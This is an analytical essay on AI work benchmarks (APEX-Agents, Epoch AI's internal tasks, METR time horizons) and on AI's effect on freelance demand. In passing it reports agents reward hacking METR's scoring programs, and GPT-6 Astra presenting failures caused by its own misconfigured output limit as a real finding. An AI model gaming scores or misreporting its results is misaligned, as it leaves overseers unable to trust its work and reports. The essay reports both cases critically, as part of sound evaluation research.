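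Freelancers' pay depends on how they use AI. Upwork (2026) found in its own marketplace data that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. When experts in established fields added AI to their services, the volume of work grew by 72% and earnings by 22%.

A more independent study had less encouraging results. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the fields most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Clients may have started to see freelancers as more interchangeable once a model could do an average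 job.

Interviews at 58 US companies suggest that firms cut outside help well before they automate whole jobs. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) is a Hungarian report on this research by Anthropic's economists. It says that nine of the companies had cut back on contractors, but only two had removed a whole job through automation and laid someone off. Two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. The economists point out that contractors' tasks are easy to describe precisely, which is why companies could outsource them. All the companies were Anthropic customers and the sample was not random, so these numbers may not hold for other firms.

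Some AI agents now try to hire people for the parts of a job that the agents cannot do. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) that clients' agents had been posting job ads on the site, so far without much success.

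## Office work that depends on context: APEX-Agents and Epoch AI's own tasks

A freelancer normally gets a brief and the files that go with it, while an employee may have to search a shared drive full of other people's half-finished projects to find the current spreadsheet. In February 2026 Brand and Burnham reviewed three tests of professional work for Epoch AI: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the newer APEX-Agents. They argued that all three are too self-contained to show whether a model could do a whole job. In each, the agent gets one written instruction and hands in one result, and nobody answers its questions or comments on a draft. The agent also doesn't have to follow a company's policies or strategy, and the test makers have removed confidential and personal data, which probably makes the material simpler.

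The review draws the fairly modest conclusion that high scores would mean professionals delegate single tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. That is a sensible reading of the tests, though the review doesn't measure how much the missing context matters.

Brand and Burnham also found a smaller problem with GDPval. More than half of its tasks rely on web research, and about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

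### A simulated firm

APEX-Agents comes closest of the three to reproducing office work. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, recruited 256 professionals with an average of 12.9 years of experience. Teams of these professionals acted out 33 projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). In one, consultants advised a company, PureLife Wellness, on which foreign markets to enter. Team members took roles such as partner or associate, and one played the customer. Over five to ten days they sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides.

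Whatever the team left behind became a "world", with 166 files on average as well as mail, chat and a calendar. The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 per profession, that an agent can do only by using the files in the relevant world. Agents cannot search the web. In one of the shorter tasks, the agent must calculate the P/E ratio (share price divided by earnings per share) of Kenvue, a maker of consumer health products, to two decimal places. It must take the price from the valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts of a particular date, which means finding both files among well over a hundred and reading the right cell in each. The division is simple, but an agent that opens the wrong year's accounts will get a wrong answer that looks plausible.

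Other tasks require more judgement. In one summarised by Brand and Burnham, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Its folders also contain files on another client and privacy laws from outside the EU.

Only 58 of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents require the agent to create or edit a file, and the rest need a written reply. The benchmark therefore tests finding and using information more than producing a polished document. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a model developer's technical report, draws much the same contrast between APEX-Agents and GDPval, which tests the quality of the finished product.

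The experts estimated that the tasks take 1.8 hours on average. To check this, other experts did 96 of them from scratch and took 1.37 hours on average. The average estimate for those 96 tasks was 1.70 hours, about a quarter too high. Short tasks can still be expensive. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average project in the Remote Labor Index.

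These trial runs also revealed minor faults in 10% of the tasks, which the team corrected before fixing similar faults elsewhere. Vidgen and colleagues report how long the experts took but not how many of their answers would have passed, so readers can't tell from this study whether a score of, say, 30% is far below a banker's or only somewhat below it.

### The launch scores

Each task has a rubric of one to ten yes-or-no criteria, about four on average, and the experts included only points that a complete answer must contain. Gemini 3 Flash judges each criterion separately, and it agreed with human experts on 736 of 747 verdicts. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects was far less accurate, probably because it is easier to check whether a reply gives the right number than whether a jeweller would accept a 3D model of a ring.

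Vidgen and colleagues ran eight agents on every task eight times. Two models whose weights anyone can download scored below 5% on a single attempt. The table shows the results for the other six.

| Model | Passes on one attempt | Average share of criteria met | Passes at least once in eight attempts | Passes all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 39.5% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
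| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 38.7% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.8% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 34.1% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 30.3% | 32.9% | 4.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash came first, although it is the smaller and cheaper of Google's two models. One reason may be that it used about eight times as many tokens per task as Gemini 3 Pro. Another may be how the experts wrote the tasks. They could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response to the output, which tends to leave tasks that are hard for those three models. The three scored almost identically, at 18.3% or 18.4%, and the two models that beat them were not used to test drafts. This doesn't prove that the ranking is distorted, since Grok 4 wasn't used either and did worse, but it is a reason not to read much into a five-point lead.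 The testing also means that the tasks are probably harder for models than a random sample of office work.

Gemini 3 Flash graded the models' work and also scored highest. Vidgen and colleagues checked 84 of the judgments it made of its own work and found one that was too lenient, about the same rate as for other models.

Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 24%, passed 13.4% of tasks on all eight attempts, 23.3% on some attempts, and 63.3% on none. Running the agent again therefore helps with less than a quarter of the tasks. If it had a 24% chance on every task, it would pass at least once on about 89% of them (1 − 0.76⁸), but it did so on only 36.7%. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5 on software tasks.

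By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best score to 30%. Comparing scores over a longer period is difficult because the test changes. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study that ran APEX-Agents with its own scaffold, used a version from early June because an update in July added connections to outside financial data. It also left each model at its default level of reasoning, whereas the public leaderboard uses the maximum. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's, although the tasks have the same origin.

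The original scaffold may also have held the models back. It gives an agent a small set of tools, and the agent has to find and add others as it works. Brand and Burnham suspected that models would do better by writing code, since many of the tools only wrap programming libraries the models already know. The published counts fit this. The eight agents made roughly 1.3 million tool calls in total, and about 280,000 of those, more than a fifth, were for adding or inspecting tools. Some of that effort would presumably have been better spent on the task.

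### Strict and lenient marking

The leaderboard counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every criterion. Many other tests publish the average share of criteria met, which can rank the same work in the opposite order.

Suppose two agents review the same ten contracts, each with four clauses that the client must hear about. Agent A finds all four clauses in three contracts and none in the other seven. Agent B finds three of the four in every contract. On average, A finds 30% of the clauses and B finds 75%. Under the strict rule, which counts a contract only if all four clauses are found, A scores 30% and B scores zero.

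The right rule depends on the client. A lawyer who will read all ten contracts anyway would rather have B's notes. A lawyer who hopes to skip the reading can't use B, because all its reviews have gaps, and can use A only if she can tell which three of its reviews are complete.

The agents in APEX-Agents resemble A more than B. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24% of tasks. If it had met each criterion independently with a probability of 39.5%, it would have passed between 10% and 14%, and nearly all of those would have been tasks with only one or two criteria. Its successes come in clusters, probably because an agent that finds the right file tends to get everything that depends on it right. It met no criteria in 40% of its runs.

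Gemini 3 Flash's average score was 39.5%, and complete passes account for 24.0 points of that. The other 15.5 points come from the 32.6% of runs that were partly right, so those runs met a little under half of their criteria on average, assuming that runs that hit the 250-step limit scored nothing. Vidgen and colleagues describe such outputs as partially useful, which seems generous for replies that lack about half of what the experts considered essential.

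The order of the models barely changes between the first two columns of the table. It changes more with the number of attempts that must succeed. Gemini 3 Pro ranks second of the six if one success in eight attempts is enough, and fifth if all eight must succeed.

On AA-Briefcase, the test of simulated office projects that last several weeks, the share of criteria a model meets can be far from the share of tasks on which it meets them all. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on just 3% of the tasks, or about three out of 91. On 31 of the tasks, no model scored even 50%.

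Companies can choose to report the more favorable score. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of assignments with several steps, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. That lead is on the test's partial-credit measure, so it doesn't show which model finishes more assignments. The scores also cover different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable, because the leaderboard dropped nine of Fable's tasks that involved a fallback model. That difference probably matters less, because even if Astra had scored 50 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest, they would explain only about 3.7 points of its lead.

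### Law

A model's average score across professions can be a poor guide to its score in any one of them. GPT-5 passed 27.3% of the banking tasks in APEX-Agents but only 15.3% of the legal ones. Gemini 3 Pro passed 23.9% of the legal tasks and 12.4% of the consulting ones. With 160 tasks per profession, each figure could easily be off by about five points, but gaps of about 12 points are probably real. The legal tasks were the longest, at an estimated 2.4 hours, compared with 1.4 hours in banking, where many tasks call for a single number.

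Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 tests models on legal assignments. The model gets a detailed brief, finds the relevant facts in several documents and applies them in a piece of legal work. In the main score, a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, gets zero however good the rest is. This strict rule suits legal work because one bad mistake can make a whole document worse than useless.

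OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2 on this test, for about a sixth of the cost. That could mean 9% against 4% or 85% against 40%, and a law firm would treat those two cases very differently. The claim also comes from the company that sells the winning model, and it doesn't show how often a practising lawyer would pass.

OpenAI's figure for AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, is more informative. One question is how much California's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, so its success rate on a single attempt must be at least that high. An analyst's manager can use this figure because it measures how consistently the model is right.

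### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work its own staff do. In the first of these tests, *How close is AI to taking my job*, senior researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that people at the organisation had done, chosen to include skills such as long-term planning and taste. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get a model to do it unaided. The models failed all three, though Ho had deliberately chosen hard tasks and gave the models only as much help as he would in a normal working day. He expected the results to change by the end of the decade.

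In October 2026 Epoch AI ran a larger version with 11 tasks and six models. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

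The score was the share of rubric items met, based on the criteria Epoch would use to assess a person's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision in every case.

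The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, although models with downloadable weights struggled even there. The models did worse on open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The most worrying fault came from a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. An experienced researcher would probably have been suspicious of so many blank answers and checked the settings before drawing any conclusion.

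Fable 5.1's typical fault was easier to see when Epoch asked it for a graphic. The model had many examples of Epoch's house style, but it crammed so much information into the chart that the message got lost. The designer who did the same task drew a clean, simple chart.

Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the rubric does not put a model 65% of the way to automating the work, because the items it meets may be the easier ones. Suppose a designer takes four hours to make a chart and spends one of those hours on the 13 easiest of the 20 rubric items, such as correct data and labelled axes. A draft that meets only those 13 items saves the designer at most an hour, and the designer still has to check it.

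They also suggest that this explains why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores. On this view, a company keeps a person on a task until the model's work is good enough to use, then hands over the whole task at once. Epoch has already partly automated one basic charting task and dropped it from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. The explanation is plausible for an organisation with high standards. It fits the freelance market less well, because demand for writing fell there while agents were still failing nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

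Dropping tasks that models can do also lowers the score. If the charting task had stayed in and Fable 5.1 had earned full marks on it, its average would have been about 68%, and it would have completed one task in 12 instead of none in 11. A test that keeps only unsolved tasks can show which work models still cannot do, but it cannot show that most of the work has been automated.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The result is striking because Fable 5.2 had just done so well on the Remote Labor Index. One reason may be that much of Epoch's work depends on knowing what the organisation would consider a good question or a good chart, which matters less in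 a freelance project with a complete brief. A verdict of "not met" can also hide a lot of progress, since models that meet 65% and 95% of a rubric both fall short of 100%.

The standard may be strict for people too. In METR's review of software repairs, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written ones, even though their projects had already accepted them. A new employee who couldn't ask a colleague might well get comments back on a first attempt at one of Epoch's tasks. The models worked under those conditions every time, so how they compare with a newcomer depends on how often a newcomer's first draft would pass.

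Eleven tasks is also a small sample. A model that could complete 20% of such tasks would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time, so a score of zero is weak evidence against a 20% success rate. It is good evidence that the October models could not do most of this work. Epoch's staff study AI, and its test includes no bookkeeping, sales or customer service, so an accountancy firm could get quite different results from the same models. However, Epoch has no model of its own to sell, and it knows from daily practice what work it would accept from its staff.

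## METR's time horizon: the longest tasks a model can finish

Epoch AI's 11 tasks could show that no model met its standard for an employee, but not how quickly models were approaching it. Measuring that pace requires tasks of a wide range of lengths, from ones that almost any model can do to ones that none can. METR has built such a set and uses it to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task on which it expects the model to succeed half the time.

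METR's plot of models' time horizons against their release dates is probably the best-known chart of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review thinks people often misinterpret the chart because its underlying measure is complicated.

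### Timing people and running models

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). The paper combines two existing sets of tasks, RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning) and HCAST (software, machine learning and cybersecurity), with 66 new short ones. The easiest tasks resemble looking up a fact on Google. Longer ones include writing a function or training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Every task comes with a program that scores the result.

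METR measures how long a task is by paying professionals to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

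METR first runs a new model on a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. METR says it then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in total. Some agents get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR uses language models, keywords and human reviewers to find these runs, and corrects their scores. The process takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some important models. In May 2026, for example, it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

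### The curve

A model usually succeeds on most short tasks and fails on most long ones, with a wide range of mixed results in between. METR summarises this by fitting a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Each model has its own fitted α and β. A larger α means a more capable model, and a larger β means that the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

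A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours would be close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in the spring of 2026. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on a 4-hour task and 1 to 1 on a 16-hour task. The task length doubles twice between those points, so each doubling halves the odds. (In the formula, β is ln 2, or about 0.69.) At 1 hour the odds are 16 to 1, a 94% chance of success, and at 32 hours they are 1 to 2, or 33%.

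The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and nobody has shown that agents must fail in this pattern. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used a public collection of mathematical programming problems, also tried a simpler curve in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs for the task. Success would fall this way if every extra hour of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The table compares the two curves when both pass through 50% at 16 hours.

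| Human time for the task | Logistic curve | Constant risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 6% |

On the Project Euler problems, the two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. This is unsurprising, since the table shows that the curves differ by only a few points up to the horizon. They differ widely for much longer tasks, so a horizon is a poor basis for estimating how often a model will finish a project four times as long.

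Two models with similar 50% horizons can also differ greatly in how fast their success rates fall as tasks get longer. In late 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Because its success rate falls so gradually between those two points, Opus 4.5 would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

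The flat slope may be partly due to chance. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version of the formula with the same slope (β) for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's version on 11 of 12 measures. If models do share a slope, an unusually low 80% horizon mostly reflects a few unlucky results on short tasks.

### Common misreadings

The time horizon does not measure how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, adds that the horizon does not measure how long an agent can run unattended.

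METR's time horizon is not the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way. The model in the example fails a third of 8-hour tasks and completes a third of 32-hour ones. Those figures are averages over many tasks, and the outcome on a given task is usually much more predictable. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's standard approach, which treats the attempts as independent, implies about 60%.

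METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a problem that a person can understand only if they remember the earlier ones.

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an 8-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any job for a day. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon in one field could have a 10-minute horizon in another.

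The people METR times are also new to the project. If they always took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as in the small experiment that tuesdaybornwhale cites, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours of an insider's work. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest an even wider gap between benchmark and workplace.

### Estimates and doubling times

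METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks at the start of 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The table gives 50% horizons. Those from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's announcement of the new set, those for GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6 from Lee, and the one for Mythos Preview from Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

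| Model | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
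| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | beyond reliable measurement |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its later figures for models up to Opus 4.5 may differ slightly from its earlier ones.

The strongest models have since gone well past Mythos Preview. Faisal says the best models can finish tasks of about a working week, which would be around 40 hours. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd calculated it from Anthropic's index of model ability, not from runs on METR's tasks.

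METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fitting a straight line through the models that were the best when they came out. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth per year. For recent models, the doubling time is about four months, or eightfold growth per year.

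That looks like an acceleration, but the numbers depend on which models and tasks are included in the fit. METR's announcement gives doubling times in days for both sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| Revised 228 | 196 | 131 | 89 |

(METR did not rerun the oldest models on the revised tasks, so the two figures since 2019 share their first three points.)

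Both rows show faster growth in recent years, which is good evidence that the acceleration is real. But the revised tasks also made growth since 2023 look faster, by lowering the estimates for old models and raising those for new ones. The estimate for GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and the one for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, which shortened the doubling time between those two models from roughly five months to under four. METR says it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again, which may shift the doubling time similarly.

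### Why 16 hours was the limit

Fitting a logistic curve requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. METR's revised set had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the longest took about 30 hours. Lee explains that when Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, it became difficult to put an upper limit on its ability.

Suppose ten tasks take a person about 24 hours each. With the slope in the example above, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 40% of them, or four. A model with a 32-hour horizon should solve 57%, or about six. Solving two more tasks is therefore enough to double the estimated horizon, and a model could easily do that by luck. METR estimates this kind of error by repeating the calculation with randomly redrawn tasks and runs, which gave a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

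That range makes it hard to say how much Opus 4.6 improved on GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier and had a horizon about half as long. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, there was no improvement, and if it was 66 hours, the horizon grew elevenfold. In a post that Lee quotes, METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its rule for fitting the trend, which *The Customer Is the Builder* follows, leaves out models above that limit. The rule is sensible, but it tends to make growth look slightly slower than it is, because near the limit it keeps low readings and drops high ones. For example, a model with a true horizon of 18 hours is left out if it is measured accurately but included if an unlucky run puts it at 14.

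The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. Longer tasks let METR fit the curve using failures as well as successes from the strongest models. But paying several people to spend weeks on each one would be expensive. Even in the previous set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

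When Mercor checked similar estimates by its experts for APEX-Agents, they were about a quarter too high. The same error in METR's long tasks would raise a horizon by about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the current pace. An error that grew with task length would matter much more, because it would also make the trend too steep.

### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human task times matter. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even if it comes from two people or a guess. Including that uncertainty in the analysis made the ranges around the horizons 14% wider. If the people METR relied on for these times were, as a group, faster or slower than usual by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of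 2.3.

When METR estimates how long a task takes people, it also leaves out those who failed. Suppose half the people who try a task give up after a day and the other half finish in three hours. METR would record three hours, although the task is harder than one that everybody finishes in that time. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the estimated horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

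The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because if all human times are too short by the same factor, all horizons are too short by that factor, which shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to about five months of progress.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope of the growth trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error because METR has not published the necessary data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating both the newest models' horizons and how fast horizons are growing.

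Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared this with how long it takes a person. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model that can do a 3-minute task can therefore usually do a 25-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

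When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this flat stretch, their estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's uncertainty ranges. This affects models from around the time of GPT-4 much more than current ones. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes, and found that the rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's original curve. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of models' ability at these tasks, even where the minutes are wrong.

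But their result is a reason for caution about longer tasks. Nobody has established that, for an AI, going from a 100-hour task to a 200-hour task adds as much difficulty as going from 10 hours to 20. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above 30 hours, a small gain in ability could raise the measured horizon from one week to several.

### Is half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, wrote about the chart in May 2026, after the result for Mythos Preview had alarmed many people online. He argues that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that reliability is the main problem with current AI. A forecaster had worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, but Marcus says this applies only to the 50% line, because many of the tasks would still be hard for a model that had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time.

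He is right about the headroom. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was 4 hours, well inside the range of METR's tasks. In the example curve, the 95% horizon is about 50 minutes and the 99% horizon about 10 minutes. The 99% horizon is probably more useful than the 16-hour figure for deciding whether to let an agent work unchecked.

METR replies that it cannot measure a 99% horizon well. That would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task in a hundred would make a perfect model fail 1% of the time. METR expects the horizon at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This is a reasonable guess but, as Marcus points out, still an extrapolation. However, the choice of 50% does not by itself make growth look faster, and the chart is mainly meant to show growth.

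Marcus also thinks that much of the recent improvement comes from tools such as code interpreters and from better scaffolds, and less from the models themselves. A small test of this came at the start of 2026, when METR moved from its own evaluation system to Inspect, a free one from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran three models on the revised tasks in both. The horizons were almost the same (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for example), so at least some changes of scaffold matter little. But agents had tools in both systems, so the comparison doesn't show what a model could do without them. For someone who wants to know what AI can do in practice, it is not very important whether the gains come from the models or from their tools and scaffolds, because nobody has to use a model without its tools.

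### Unrealistic tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His main objections are that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a very small, biased sample of its own peers.

METR largely concedes that its tasks differ from real ones. Kwa and colleagues listed several differences. A program must be able to score the result, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent doesn't cooperate or compete with anyone and rarely has to manage a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. The paper also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR argues that complete instructions make the comparison fair, since neither the person nor the agent knows the project's history.

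The people METR timed are unusual, since most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds. If they are faster than typical engineers, METR's task times are too short for a typical engineer, and its horizons understate how well models compare with one. But they were also unfamiliar with the project, which lengthened their times, and METR thinks its times are probably longer than professionals would need in their everyday work. Neither bias would change the doubling time much unless it differed between short and long tasks.

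Witkin's point about realism is more serious, because rerunning the statistics cannot answer it. If agents improve quickly at tidy tasks and slowly at messy ones, METR's trend could be entirely correct and still be a bad guide to what happens in offices. METR's best evidence against this is that it found similar growth in other fields. But Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the measure on questions about videos, the time a person needed poorly predicted whether a model would succeed, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically valuable tasks. Where human time does not predict success, a time horizon has little meaning. Human time does predict success well on METR's software tasks, so the chart is at least a sound measure of progress in that kind of work.

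### Exponential growth or a curve that levels off

Many things that grow exponentially for a while, such as epidemics, later slow down and stop. Critics therefore ask why METR fits an exponential trend instead of an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens. METR answers that it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of where the curve flattens.

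Exponential growth and the early part of an S-shaped curve with a high ceiling are too similar to tell apart in METR's data. If the time horizon followed a standard curve of this kind with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it would be only 1.6% below the initial exponential when it reached 16 hours. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the gap would be 16%. Either gap would be too small to detect, because METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than twice the estimate.

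METR is right not to fit a ceiling, but the lack of slowing so far is only weak evidence that no ceiling exists. A trend that fits past horizons well gives little warning of a limit until models get close to it. Any ceiling could be a thousand hours, or so high that it makes no practical difference.

Growth could instead be faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve whose growth keeps speeding up until it becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential fitted much better, but their data ended in March 2025. Doubling times have since become shorter, whereas an exponential has a constant doubling time. Some of the change comes from the new tasks, and the rest could be a one-off shift to a faster exponential. There are still too few recent models to distinguish such a shift from growth that keeps accelerating.

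## Tasks that no program can check

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score each attempt, as it can for code and formal proofs. Until its November 2026 update, METR also estimated time horizons from tasks that a program could score. No program can score the choice of a research direction. If a laboratory spends six months on one of five ideas for improving its models and the idea fails, the researchers have only one result, and they still don't know whether another idea would have done better or whether they carried this one out badly.

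Companies can pay experts to score judgement tasks, but that gets expensive. GDPval's graders needed roughly an hour per verdict, and at that rate scoring 100,000 attempts would take about 50 people a year of full-time work. Using another model to score them would cost far less, but the training would then reward whatever that model scores highly. On freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed more than twice as many deliverables as human graders.

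Many jobs mix tasks that a program can check with tasks that it can't. A program can check whether a function returns the right number, but only another programmer can judge whether the next person to work on it will understand it.

### METR's judgement tests

In November Kinniment and colleagues added judgement tasks from AI research to METR's tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is hard even for specialists, because they have to pick an ability worth measuring, write tasks that current models neither all pass nor all fail, and find a scoring rule that a model can't exploit.

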